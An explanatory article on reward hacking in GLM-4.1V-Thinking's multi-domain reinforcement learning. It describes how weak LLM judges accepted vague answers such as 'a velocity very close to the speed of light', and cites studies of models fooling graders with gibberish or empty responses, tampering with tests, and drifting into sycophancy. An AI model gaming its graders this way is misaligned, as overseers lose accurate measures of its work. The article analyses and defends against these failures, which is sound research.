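# GLM-4.1V-Thinking: how reward hacking in one domain destabilised multi-domain reinforcement learning

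## What was the team training, and how does a verifier teach a model?

GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking is a vision-language model that takes images or video together with text, writes out a chain of reasoning, and answers in text. The Chinese company Zhipu AI, which now publishes as Z.ai, and Tsinghua University released it in July 2025. In the accompanying technical report, the team described a training run in which weak automatic graders for some kinds of question let the model collect reward without answering better. The model's scores then fell even on science and mathematics questions that had a good grader, and the team concluded that one weak grader can make training collapse in every domain at once.

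That is a strong claim, and judging it takes some knowledge of how a grade becomes a change in a model.

The "9B" in the name stands for 9 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The team started from an existing language model, GLM-4-9B-0414, and intended the new model for visual tasks ranging from solving a physics problem with a diagram to operating a website from screenshots. The failed run happened during development, and the released model worked well. According to the team's code repository, *GLM-V*, it led others of about its size on 23 of 28 benchmarks and outperformed Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a model eight times larger, on 18.

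The team released GLM-4.5V, with 106 billion parameters, on 11 August 2025 and extended the report to cover it. Version 6, dated 1 January 2026, also covers GLM-4.6V. These revisions keep the passage on weak graders, which describes a run from before July 2025.

### Three stages of training

The team began by pre-training the model on a very large mixture of images and text for 120,000 steps, and then on video, high-resolution images and longer sequences for another 10,000.

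In the second stage, supervised fine-tuning, the team trained the model to imitate long worked examples. Each example had a thinking part, with the false starts and checks of careful reasoning, and an answer part. If a question had one definite answer, the example put it between two special markers so that a program could find it. The team intended this stage to teach a style of thinking and answering, and did not expect it to add knowledge.

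The third stage was reinforcement learning (RL), which needs no worked examples. The model writes its own response, called a rollout, to a training question. A grader scores the rollout, and the training procedure makes high-scoring responses more likely. The team's comparison suggests that final performance depends heavily on this stage. Doubling the supervised fine-tuning from 1,000 to 2,000 steps raised the average score by about two points before RL, but after RL both versions scored nearly the same.

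The team ran RL on many domains at once, a domain being one family of tasks with its own data and its own grading. The mixture included:

- STEM problems (mathematics, physics, chemistry)
- charts and optical character recognition (OCR), which means reading text in images
- long documents
- grounding, where the model must give the coordinates of a box around a named object
- GUI agents, which operate a phone, computer or website through its screen
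- video
- general questions about images

Short pilot runs on each domain helped the team set the proportions. Every update then used all of these domains to train the same set of parameters.

The main reason to mix domains is that skills seem to carry over between them. *GLM-5V-Turbo* (2026), the team's report on a successor model that underwent joint RL on more than 30 categories of task, says that reasoning habits from one domain sometimes produced measurable gains in another. It also reports that domains interfere with each other less in RL than in supervised fine-tuning. The failed run is more interesting because the team that reported its collapse across domains generally regards multi-domain RL as the stable option.

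### What a verifier does

The GLM team used two kinds of reward. The first comes from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which suits questions whose answers can be checked. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the term. It took the standard method of training on human preferences and replaced the reward model, a neural network that has learned to score responses, with a verification function. A verifiably correct answer earned a fixed reward and anything else earned zero. The second kind of reward still comes from a reward model. The GLM team used it where there was no reference answer, as in open-ended writing.

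RLVR can teach a model a lot with very little information. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model called R1-Zero without supervised fine-tuning. Simple rules rewarded it for correct final answers and correct formatting. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. DeepSeek did not use neural reward models for these reasoning tasks because it had seen models learn to exploit them in large-scale training.

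In RLVR, the verifier is the program that checks the model's answers. Suppose the model sees a bar chart and has to say by how many percentage points a company's market share grew, and the reference answer is 12. The rollout may be thousands of words long, but the verifier uses only the final answer, which it extracts from between the two markers. It then compares that answer with the reference. For a number, this takes a few lines of code, perhaps with a small tolerance for rounding. The verifier returns a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.

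Some tasks need partial credit. For OCR, the team's verifier counts the single-character edits that would turn the model's transcription into the correct one, divides by the length of the longer text, and subtracts the result from 1. A model that reads "INVOICE" as "INVOCE" has dropped one letter out of seven and gets 1 − 1/7, or about 0.86. For grounding, the reward is the share of boxes that overlap the correct ones enough.

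Comparison gets harder when the answer is a phrase. If the reference is "the woman in the green coat" and the model writes "the lady wearing green", exact matching would reject a correct answer. Verifiers for such questions therefore often contain an LLM judge, a language model that decides whether two answers mean the same thing. Training on these questions still counts as RLVR, because "verifiable" means that a reference answer exists, not that the verifier is always right. But the reward now depends on a neural network that can make mistakes, which is what DeepSeek was trying to avoid.

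Even a verifier that judges every answer correctly does not check the reasoning. A rollout that misreads two bars and gets 12 by luck earns the same reward as one that reads both correctly. The GLM team listed among its models' limitations that they sometimes reach correct answers through incorrect steps, and that training may reinforce those steps.

### From reward to update: GRPO

A reward of 1 does not by itself tell the training procedure how hard to push. On an easy question a correct answer is nothing special, and on a very hard one it is worth a lot. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced for a mathematics model and the GLM team adopted, deals with this by grading on a curve. The model answers the same question several times, and each rollout competes only with the others in its group. Suppose the group has $G$ rollouts, whose rewards have the average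 $\mu$ and the standard deviation $\sigma$. If rollout $i$ earns the reward $r_i$, its advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

that is, its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. With a positive advantage, the update makes the tokens of that rollout (the word fragments it consists of) more likely. With a negative one, it makes them less likely. Every token in the rollout gets the same advantage, good steps and bad steps alike. A clipping rule limits how far the probabilities can profitably move in one update.

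If two of eight rollouts are right, the rewards are two 1s and six 0s, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each right answer therefore has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433, about +1.73, and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.25 / 0.433, about −0.58. The two positive advantages add up to about 3.46 and the six negative ones to about −3.46. The advantages in every group sum to zero, so one rollout's advantage can rise only if the total for the others falls.

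(These figures divide by $G$ when computing the standard deviation. Some software divides by $G - 1$, which would give +1.62 and −0.54. *OR Else* (2026) mentions this convention among the things that affect the estimate, though the signs stay the same. Eight is also just a convenient number. DeepSeek sampled 16 rollouts per question for R1-Zero.)

The same arithmetic for other groups of eight gives:

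| Right answers | Mean reward | Advantage of each right answer | Advantage of each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | none present | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.25 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.5 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.875 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | none present |

A lone success gets by far the largest push of any right answer, partly because GRPO divides by the standard deviation. Without the division, a lone success would get 0.875 and a success in an evenly split group 0.5. The division raises the ratio between them from 1.75 to 2.65. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this as a known bias of GRPO towards questions on which the answers vary little. Some researchers drop the division for that reason, but the book points out that this gives less weight to questions where only a few attempts succeeded, which may be where the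 model has most to learn.

In the first and last rows of the table, all eight rollouts are right or all eight are wrong, so each reward equals the mean and the numerator is zero. The standard deviation is also zero, which makes the formula undefined, and implementations such as the one in *SCOPE-RL* (2026) set the advantage to zero. The model then learns nothing from these rollouts, even when a human teacher could correct all eight answers, because GRPO only rewards a rollout for doing better than others in its group.

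*LEEPS* (2026) calls these zero-variance groups. They become a practical problem as a model improves. In *DAPO* (2025), the number of questions that the model always answered correctly kept rising during training, so the developers discarded those questions and sampled replacements. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) sets out the standard form of GRPO, in which a zero-variance group affects the model only through a KL penalty, a term that pulls the model back towards an earlier version of itself whatever the rewards are. The GLM team removed this penalty after finding that it held back the model's abilities, so zero-variance groups contribute nothing in its setup.

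GRPO can also reinforce lucky guesses. A model that guesses at random on a four-option multiple-choice question will be right in two rollouts out of eight on average. GRPO will then reinforce both correct rollouts, including their reasoning, with an advantage of +1.73. Over many questions these effects should partly cancel out, but they add noise to every update. The GLM team rewrote multiple-choice questions as fill-in-the-blank questions for this reason.

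### Reward hacking

This kind of luck is random, but a wrong answer that reliably earns reward is a worse problem because the model can learn to produce it.

Suppose the task is to read the total from a photographed receipt, and the verifier accepts any answer containing the correct figure, 18.40. Seven rollouts each give one wrong amount and get 0. The eighth lists every number on the receipt and gets 1. By the table above, its advantage is +2.65, the same as if it had given only the correct total. The update makes the model slightly more likely to list every number on the next receipt, and after enough updates it may do so every time. Its reward would then be high, but it would be no better at finding the total than before training.

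This is called reward hacking, which means raising the reward by exploiting a flaw in the grading instead of doing the task better. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) separates two forms of it. In one, common among coding agents, the model tampers with the test itself, such as by overwriting the file that checks its program. In the other, the model leaves the grader alone and produces answers that the grader accepts, without doing the reasoning the task was supposed to require. The receipt is an example of the second form, and so is what the GLM team found. Neither form requires the model to intend to cheat, because GRPO reinforces any answer whose reward is above the group's average, regardless of how the model produced it.

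Researchers often distinguish between two rewards. The intended reward is for what the designers want, here a correctly read total, while the proxy reward is what the verifier actually gives. Training uses only the proxy reward. More training may not correct a model that has drifted into listing every number, even though honest readings also earn full marks. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) points out that a pass-or-fail verifier gives the same reward to every answer it accepts, so a model that already passes by listing numbers gains nothing by learning to read the total.

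## What happened when some verifiers were weak, and why could the damage spread?

The published evidence for the failed run is one figure, its caption and a paragraph of commentary in the team's technical report, *GLM-4.1V-Thinking* (2025). The figure plots the model's training reward and, below it, the model's benchmark scores.

The team had tuned the STEM verifier carefully, but not the verifiers for two domains labelled "other-single-image" and "other-multi-image". Judging by their names, these domains held questions about one or several images that fitted no other category. On the single-image questions, the model adjusted its outputs in ways that raised its reward but not its accuracy, which the team calls reward noise. On the multi-image questions, the model learned shortcuts that repeatedly fooled the verifier, which the team calls reward hacking. The difference seems to be one of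 degree, since in both domains the model gained reward from a flaw in the grading.

After step 150, the STEM reward stopped growing and the overall multimodal benchmark score declined. Scores dropped sharply on three STEM-related benchmarks: MMMU (university-level questions with images, in many subjects), MathVista (mathematics problems with figures) and AI2D (school science diagrams). The team concluded that the multi-image flaw had "led to model collapse across all domains", and more generally that "any weak verifier can destabilize and collapse the entire training".

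"All domains" is broader than the declines the team describes. They describe no separate declines in OCR, grounding, GUI agents or video, and an overall score can fall because a few of its parts fall.

Oddly, the STEM reward also only stalled while the STEM benchmarks dropped. If the STEM verifier was accurate, the model was still answering its training questions about as well as before while getting worse at similar test questions. Perhaps it had begun to memorise the training questions. Or perhaps its way of answering had changed in a way that lowered only its test scores, since MMMU and AI2D are mostly multiple choice and the team had rewritten such questions for training. The team does not discuss the gap. The evidence for a collapse is the drop in benchmark scores, because the stall alone might have been harmless. In one pilot run, the model passed 90% accuracy on over half of its questions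 within 200 steps, which left little reward to gain.

### How a vague answer earns reward

The team's two examples of shortcuts come from separate pilot experiments, not from this run. In those experiments, a model learned to exploit a badly designed verifier after more than 500 training iterations. Asked to count something, the model answered "a correct number between 0 and 10". Asked for a speed in a relativity problem, it answered "a velocity very close to the speed of light". Some LLM judges gave these answers a high reward.

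This mistake is easy to understand. If the reference answer is 7, it is a number between 0 and 10, so a judge that looks for a contradiction between the answer and the reference will not find one. The word "correct" adds only a claim that the judge has to check. The answer also fits almost any question about a small number of objects, so the model can give it without looking at the image. The second example comes from physics, which shows that a STEM question can have a weak verifier too.

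Other models have used cruder tricks. In *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025), a study of verifiers for mathematics, most of the answers that fooled a small fine-tuned LLM verifier were single symbols or gibberish. At each checkpoint, the researchers had GPT-4o regrade the model's answers to 1,000 training questions. This let them date the problem to about iteration 450, when the training reward and GPT-4o's grades began to diverge. The GLM team does not describe using a second grader like this for its failed run.

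GRPO's advantage calculation shows why a fooled judge does so much harm. If one of the six wrong rollouts in the earlier group of eight gives the vague answer and the judge accepts it, the rewards become three 1s and five 0s. The mean is then 0.375 and the standard deviation is √(0.375 × 0.625), or about 0.484, so each accepted answer has an advantage of 0.625 / 0.484, or about +1.29. With a sound judge, the vague answer would have had an advantage of about −0.58. Instead, the update reinforces it as much as the two right answers, whose own advantage falls from about +1.73 to +1.29.

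The next table shows what happens as vague answers become more common. The last column adds up the advantages of the right answers.

| Right | Vague but accepted | Wrong and rejected | Advantage of each accepted answer | Advantage of each rejected answer | Total for right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 6 | +1.73 | −0.58 | 3.46 |
| 2 | 1 | 5 | +1.29 | −0.77 | 2.58 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | +0.58 | −1.73 | 1.15 |
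| 2 | 6 | 0 | 0 | none present | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 7 | +2.65 | −0.38 | none present |

With four vague answers in the group, an honest wrong answer gets −1.73, so the update pushes the model hard away from trying and failing. With six, every rollout gets full marks, so the group has no further effect and the model keeps giving vague answers. In the last row, the model cannot yet answer the question, and the vague answer gets the same large push as the list of numbers from the receipt.

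This explains how a model gets worse at questions where the judge is fooled, but not why it got worse at STEM. A sound STEM verifier rejects a vague answer, which then gets a negative advantage whenever another rollout in its group is right. So if the model did give vague answers to STEM questions, training on those questions was discouraging them.

### One run with two weak verifiers

The team blames the multi-image verifier, but the single-image verifier was also weak in that run. Either flaw may have caused the damage alone, or the damage may have required both. The team describes no matched run in which it repaired only the multi-image verifier, which would have helped distinguish these possibilities. It also reports no repeat runs, so readers cannot know how often the same set-up would collapse.

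The team also doesn't say how bad either verifier was, for instance what share of wrong answers it accepted. The team warns in its summary of findings that "even a slight weakness" in one reward signal can collapse the whole process, but without a measurement we can't tell whether the flaws in this run were slight. The kind of flaw may matter as well. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) planted errors in an arithmetic verifier and found that some patterns of wrongly accepted answers only held the model at a mediocre level, while others made its performance collapse.

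One run would be more convincing if RL were otherwise dependable, but the team found that it was not. In early experiments, minor changes in the set-up produced large differences in how deeply the model reasoned or in the style of its output. The team also names several other causes of instability or collapse:

- Poor cold-start data, meaning the worked examples from supervised fine-tuning. A model that had learned from many meaningless chains of thought became severely unstable in RL, and training sometimes collapsed.
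- An entropy loss, which is a training term that encourages varied output. It could make the model produce garbled text and eventually collapse, so the team removed it.
- A top-p setting below 1. At 0.9, for example, the model samples only from the likeliest tokens that together make up 90% of the probability. The team found that this raised the risk of garbled text over time, possibly because the model never practised rare tokens.

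In its account of the failed run, the team does not say whether any of these was present. Garbled text would probably have been obvious, and the team mentions none, which counts somewhat against the last two. Poor cold-start data is harder to rule out. The team writes in one passage that such data can make training collapse. In another, it writes that RL "remains effective" after cold-start training on examples with inconsistent formatting and repetition, although cleaner data gave more stable training and better results. Presumably the outcome depends on how bad the data is, and the same could be true of verifiers.

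Training became more stable in later versions, but the team credits both better reward design and better cold-start data, so the improvement doesn't isolate the effect of the verifiers either.

The team surely saw more than it published, and weak verifiers are a plausible cause of what happened. The run supports the warning that weak verifiers may damage training well beyond their own domains, but not the stronger claim that any weak verifier, however small its flaw and share of the data, puts a whole run at risk.

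### Does learning cross between domains?

A flaw in one domain can hurt another only if training on the first changes how the model behaves on the second. The team tested for this effect in a separate experiment, using training that worked.

The team started five RL runs from the same fine-tuned model. Four used a single domain each: STEM, OCR and charts, grounding, or GUI agents. The fifth mixed all four in the proportions the team used for GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking. Each single-domain run processed as many samples as that domain contributed to the mixture. The team then tested every model on the four domains and on general questions about images, for which none of the runs had any training data.

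Training in one domain improved performance in others. Training on STEM alone improved grounding, GUI tasks and general image questions. Training on OCR and charts improved STEM, GUI tasks and general image questions. Training on GUI tasks improved all five areas, perhaps because operating a screen combines reading, locating and reasoning. Training on the mixture of domains beat every single-domain run in STEM, in OCR and charts, and in general image questions, but not in grounding or GUI tasks.

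Matching the samples per domain was a good choice. The mixed model saw no more STEM questions than the STEM-only model and still did better at STEM, so the other domains must have helped. (The mixed run was longer in total, however, so the result does not show that mixing is better for a fixed amount of training.)

A bad habit learned from multi-image questions could plausibly harm performance in physics if a useful skill learned from charts can improve it. But the experiment measured only helpful transfer, and it had no multi-image domain, so it can't be used to estimate how strongly such questions affect STEM.

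The sharp drop in STEM is surprising because STEM received good rewards throughout, and the team has generally found that domains interfere less in RL than in supervised fine-tuning. The team also found that a model can keep its abilities quite well in domains that RL neglects, provided they are unrelated to the ones it trains on. One possible explanation is that STEM is closely related to multi-image questions, since both require careful looking and reasoning. Another is that domains interfere little when all the rewards are sound but a lot when some are not. If neither is right, something other than the verifiers may have contributed to the collapse.

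### How the damage might have spread

The team did not test how the damage travelled. The following routes are hypotheses, and more than one could have operated at once.

All domains train the same parameters, so an update that makes an answer more likely on one question can make it more likely on others. In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) studied this in a model small enough to compute the probability of every possible answer. Its task was to multiply two numbers from 2 to 9, which gives 64 questions. The verifier accepted both the correct product and a planted wrong answer. The researchers kept the number of planted errors constant and varied how many questions shared the same one.

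They built on a formula from earlier work. For small, exact training steps, the change in the probability of answer $y$ to question $x$ is

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log \pi(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x'} \text{Cov}_{y'}\Big[\,r(x',y'),\; K\big((x,y),(x',y')\big)\Big]$$

Here $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives answer $y$ to question $x$, $N$ is the number of questions, and $r(x', y')$ is the reward for answer $y'$ to question $x'$. The covariance is over the answers the model might give to $x'$. $K$ measures how much an update that makes $y'$ more likely on $x'$ also makes $y$ more likely on $x$. If every question had its own parameters, $K$ would be zero for any two different questions, and training on one question could not affect the answers to another.

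When questions share parameters, those that accept a wrong answer make it more likely across all questions, and those that reject it make it less likely. The experiments fit this. The researchers tracked the share of rewarded answers that were wrong, which was about 13% before RL. Under GRPO with eight rollouts, that share fell by about 10 percentage points when each question accepted a different wrong answer, and rose by about 66 points when all of them accepted the same one. In a version of the experiment without sampling, the researchers gave each question its own copy of the model, and the number of questions that shared a wrong answer then made almost no difference.

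Shared parameters can suppress a hack as well as spread it. Under simplifying assumptions, Li and colleagues show that training on the other questions makes a wrong answer more likely only if the share of questions accepting it is larger than the model's current pass rate. If the model passes 60% of the time and only 20% of questions accept a vague answer, the other questions make that answer less likely on balance. By this reasoning, a weak verifier in a small domain should often be harmless, contrary to the GLM team's general claim. However, the share has to be weighted by how likely the model is to give the answer to each question and by how strongly the questions affect one another. If the model were vague almost only on multi-image questions, the STEM verifier would have few vague answers to reject. The GLM team does not report what share of the mixture its two weak domains made up.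 Results from 64 multiplication questions with planted errors also may not carry over to a vision-language model that finds its own shortcuts.

The damage may spread through general habits rather than particular answers. A model that has learned that vague answers earn rewards, or that it need not look closely at images, might carry that habit into STEM. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) gives some support for this. The researchers trained a model to exploit rewards in one domain and tested it in others. Learning to game coding tasks raised its rate of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) from 36.2% to 58.7%, although it had received no reward for sycophancy. Learning sycophancy raised its gaming of coding tasks from 4.2% to 28.3%.

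In those experiments, however, the model was not also being trained to behave well in the second domain. In the GLM run, a careless habit should have lowered the model's reward on STEM questions, but that reward stalled, with no reported fall. To explain the results, the habit would have to hurt benchmark scores more than training reward. A sample of the model's benchmark answers from before and after step 150 might show whether it had become vague, but the team published none.

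Another possibility is that the hacked questions had too much influence on each update. Training averages the updates from all domains, so domains with larger updates change the model more. In *Imbalanced Gradients in RL Post-Training of Multi-Task LLMs*, Wu, Samanta and colleagues (2025) trained models with GRPO on equal amounts of several tasks and measured the gradient from each, meaning the direction and size of the change it would make to the model. In one mixture, the squared size of the gradient from programming tasks was up to 15 times that from mathematics problems. Among three sets of mathematics questions, the squared size for simple arithmetic was up to 33 times that for the others, which is like training on arithmetic with a learning rate 5.7 times higher (the square root of 33). The tasks with the largest gradients did not improve the most.

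A weak domain could dominate the updates in the same way without the model learning anything useful, but this should become less likely as the hack succeeds. Wu and colleagues found that gradients shrank within each task as its reward rose, and a group in which the judge accepts every answer contributes nothing to the update. An erratic judge makes the problem more likely. If it sometimes accepts a vague answer and sometimes rejects it, groups stay mixed and keep producing updates that have little to do with accuracy. This could describe the single-image verifier, whose reward noise the team's explanation does not emphasise.

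Lastly, the damage could spread more easily because the GLM team removed the KL penalty. The penalty would have applied to STEM questions too, so it would have resisted drift there even if the cause lay in another domain.

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, note that several recent projects have dropped the penalty when training with rule-based rewards. They warn that dropping it risks reward hacking when the grader is a reward model or an LLM judge. The GLM mixture used both kinds of reward, so dropping the penalty may have been risky for the questions graded by a judge, even though it was reasonable for numerical answers.

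Still, the penalty probably would not have prevented the collapse. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained models with LLM judges in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, and left the penalty out because it had not improved their results. In the multiplication experiments of Li and colleagues, a strong penalty reduced accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1% when the verifier accepted a different wrong answer for each question, because it kept the model at its original mix of right and wrong answers among those the verifier accepted. The GLM team also trained its released model without the penalty, so removing it cannot have been enough to cause the collapse.

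## How did the team repair the grading, and what did curriculum sampling add?

The team left the KL penalty out and worked on the verifiers instead. *GLM-4.5V and GLM-4.1V-Thinking* (2025), the extended version of the team's technical report, describes a reward system in which each domain has its own verifier. The team first chose questions that a verifier can grade precisely. For example, a verifier can grade an answer about when an event happens in a video more precisely than a caption, because a request for a caption has no clearly right answer.

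### Finding the answer

A verifier has to find the final answer in a response before grading it. A language model can extract the answer, which lets the model in training write naturally. The team found this worked when answers were single numbers or came from a fixed range. On the full mixture, extraction was often inaccurate because the answers varied too much for any prompt to cover every case. Some responses also looped or ran longer than the text the extracting model usually handled. Each extraction error led to a grading error, even if the comparison that followed was sound.

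The team therefore had the verifier check only the text between two markers, called box tokens, that surround the final answer. Many earlier projects used LaTeX's box command, which encloses the answer in curly brackets. The brackets become ambiguous when the answer is a complicated function call, as it can be for a GUI agent. The team's markers are new entries in the model's vocabulary, so a program can easily tell them apart from ordinary text. The team advises against leaving the model to learn to use them during RL, because frequent format errors mix rewards for format with rewards for correctness and may destabilise training.

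Another reason to distrust a language model as an extractor is that it may copy the reference answer. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, Yu, Wang and colleagues at Huawei (2026) tested a grader for vision-language training on responses that reasoned about a question but never gave a final answer. The grader wrongly gave credit in 11.5% of cases when its extractor could not see the reference answer, and in 15.7% when it could. The extractor probably copied the reference answer when it could see it, which a rule that reads the text between two markers can't do.

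However, the model can put a vague answer such as "a correct number between 0 and 10" inside box tokens as easily as "7", so the comparison step still has to reject it.

### Comparing it with the reference

The right way to compare an answer with the reference depends on the task. If the reference is "43" and the model answers "43.0", the answer is correct in mathematics and earns a reward of 1. In OCR, where the task is to copy the text on the page, the model has added two characters. The longer text has four characters, so the edit-distance reward is 1 − 2/4 = 0.5.

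The team's main verifiers work as follows:

| Domain | How the verifier compares answers | Can an LLM judge decide? |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Numbers: match within a tolerance. Other answers: exact match or judge | Yes |
| Physics, chemistry | As in mathematics, but a judge handles answers with units | Yes |
| Charts | Numbers: as in mathematics, except years. Text: exact match, then judge | Yes |
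| OCR | Edit distance | No |
| General image questions, spatial reasoning | Exact match, then judge | Yes |
| Long documents, guessing where a photo was taken | Judge compares meanings | Yes |
| Grounding | Share of boxes that overlap enough | No |
| GUI agents | Actions: type of action and box overlap. Questions: exact match or judge | For questions |
| Video | Exact match or judge | Yes |

Even the purely numerical rules need care. For charts, the team uses a relative tolerance, so the permitted error grows with the size of the number. This suits a value read off an axis but not a year. With a tolerance of 1%, 2001 would pass when the correct year is 2020, which is presumably why the team made years an exception.

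The same problem can arise in mathematics. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) gave answers that were wrong by exactly one to a checker with a relative tolerance of one part in 10,000. The checker rejected all of them when the correct answer was below 10,000, and accepted every one it could process when the correct answer was 10,000 or more. Whether the GLM verifier has this flaw depends on its tolerance and on whether it treats whole numbers separately.

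For grounding, the verifier divides the area that two boxes share by the total area they cover, a ratio called intersection over union (IoU). Suppose the correct box is 10 units square and the model's box is the same size but 2 units to the right. They share 80 square units and cover 120 in total, so the IoU is 0.67. The box counts if its IoU exceeds a threshold. The team doesn't say in its summary whether the reward divides the number of boxes that count by the number of correct boxes or by the number the model drew. Dividing by the number of correct boxes might let a model gain by scattering boxes across the image, while dividing by the number drawn would penalise that.

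### Other repairs

The team recommends unit tests for each verifier, which are small checks that it grades known answers correctly. The answers used in the tests should resemble those the model gives in that domain, and the team revises the grading rules when a test fails. This catches careless mistakes, but developers can only test for tricks they have thought of or already seen. The vague answers in the pilot experiments appeared after more than 500 iterations, so tests based on the model's early answers would probably have missed them.

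A separate set of checks covers format and style:

- A response to an open-ended question gets a minimal reward if it contains box tokens, which belong only in answers to checkable questions.
- A response gets a low reward if it mixes Chinese and English extensively or repeats large blocks of text.
- A reward model scores how fluent the answer is and how well it follows the instructions.

These checks discourage garbled output. A vague answer in good English would pass them.

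The team also reduced two sources of random error. A rollout that reaches the length limit before giving an answer normally scores zero, even if its reasoning was sound, so the team cuts the thinking short and prompts the model to answer, which gives the verifier something to grade. The other source is lucky guessing, which the fill-in-the-blank questions avoid. However, these questions can be harder to grade, because a program can check a letter perfectly, while a phrase may need an LLM judge. Some questions also can't be converted, such as "Which of these is a mammal?", which has many right answers without its options. Yu and colleagues converted a question only if a model judged that it still had one correct answer. In one of their datasets, the conversion cut the share of multiple-choice questions from 31.8% to 8.8%.

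The team released the code for its reward system on 16 July 2025, according to *GLM-V*. The documentation for Zhipu AI's *VLM Reward System* lists separate verifiers for multi-image questions and for counting, the two kinds of task where the team had reported hacking most clearly. Neither this documentation nor the team's account of its reward system explains how the multi-image verifier differs from the one that failed.

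### What a model could still exploit

An LLM judge can decide at least some rewards in ten of the twelve domains the team lists. In several of them, an answer goes to the judge only if it fails an exact-match check. This check can accept answers but not reject them, so it doesn't stop wrong answers from reaching the judge, including those written to fool the judge.

*From Accuracy to Robustness* shows both the benefit and the risk of this design. On mathematics questions, more than 99% of the answers that rule-based verifiers accepted were correct, but the verifiers rejected about 14% of correct answers. Adding an off-the-shelf language model as a second stage raised the trained model's average benchmark score from 55.0 to 57.3 and lengthened training by about a quarter. The fine-tuned judge was also used as a second stage after rules and had been more accurate than the off-the-shelf model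 in tests before training, but a model learned to fool it with single symbols and gibberish.

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, reports a similar contrast on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. One rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, while an LLM verifier rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones.

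LLM judges can even accept answers with no content. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested ten such responses in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*. Each was a blank, a punctuation mark or a stock phrase that might open a solution. On questions from many subjects, Qwen2.5-72B accepted them 51.4% of the time on average, GPT-4o 10.4% and Claude 4 Sonnet 0.7%. The researchers discovered the problem when one of their training runs collapsed. The model's responses had shrunk to fewer than 30 tokens, and a judge based on Qwen2.5-72B kept rewarding them.

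Yet in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Qwen2.5-72B accepted only 0.4% of answers made of empty symbols. The two studies used different questions, prompts and symbols, so a judge's error rate depends on more than the choice of model. A developer has to measure it on the actual training set-up, and keep measuring it as the trained model's answers change.

Newer judges still make mistakes that resemble the GLM team's examples. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) examines errors by frontier models including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.7, and identifies one common failure as treating partial evidence as if it met the whole requirement. A judge makes much the same mistake when it accepts "a velocity very close to the speed of light" in place of a number.

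One alternative is to leave the judge out of training. *StudyBench* (2026), a benchmark about learning olympiad-level problem solving from textbooks, uses rules followed by a judge for evaluation but only the rules as an RL reward. However, the rules alone accepted only 739 of the 2,492 answers that the two stages accepted together, or about 30%. The GLM team's choice to keep a judge is understandable, since its training mixture is full of open questions about images.

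Another option is a better judge. Zhao and colleagues cut 20,000 model responses to their first sentence, labelled them as wrong and added them to a judge's training data. The resulting judges accepted almost none of the ten empty responses. However, this test used fixed answers, and a model in training may find new ones. More encouragingly, *From Accuracy to Robustness* also tested a verifier that gives a verdict without writing out any reasoning first. Its rewards stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's throughout an RL run.

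### Choosing questions of the right difficulty

The team's other main contribution to RL, Reinforcement Learning with Curriculum Sampling (RLCS), deals with wasted rollouts. Generating rollouts takes up most of the training time, and many of them teach the model nothing because every rollout in their group is right. Such groups must have been common in the pilot run where over half of the questions passed 90% accuracy after 200 steps. If each of eight rollouts has a 90% chance of being right, all eight are right 0.9⁸ = 43% of the time, rising to 92% at 99% accuracy.

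RLCS tries to spend rollouts on questions that the model sometimes gets right:

1. Before training, several existing vision-language models or earlier RL checkpoints attempt every question. The team records pass@k, which measures whether at least one of k attempts succeeds, and combines it with difficulty ratings from human experts. This sorts the questions into tiers from very easy to very hard.
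2. During training, the team records how the current model does on each question and updates the difficulty labels.
3. At each iteration, the team adjusts how often it samples from each tier. It reduces the share of questions that are currently too easy or too hard and increases the share in between.

Problems in the middle difficulty tiers are useful because the group of answers sampled for each one nearly always contains both right and wrong answers. At 50% accuracy, more than 99% of groups of eight are mixed. The team does not give a formula for the sampling weights.

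Some groups will still be all right or all wrong, and if their number fluctuates, so does the amount of useful data in each update. The team therefore generates more groups than it needs. The oversampling factor is

$$\text{expansion ratio} = \frac{1}{1 - \text{invalid share}}$$

where the invalid share is the fraction of groups in the previous iteration that were all right or all wrong. If 60% were invalid, the ratio is 1 / 0.4 = 2.5. To get 512 usable groups, the team would generate 1,280 and expect 40% of them, or 512, to be mixed.

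The team smooths this ratio with an exponential moving average, which blends each new value into the running average so that one unusual iteration has little effect. If the new value had a weight of 10%, for instance, a jump from 2.0 to 2.5 would raise the factor only to 2.05. The team then keeps the generated groups with the most even split between right and wrong answers. DAPO samples replacements until the batch is full for a similar purpose, but here the number of rollouts is known in advance, so they are easier to generate in parallel.

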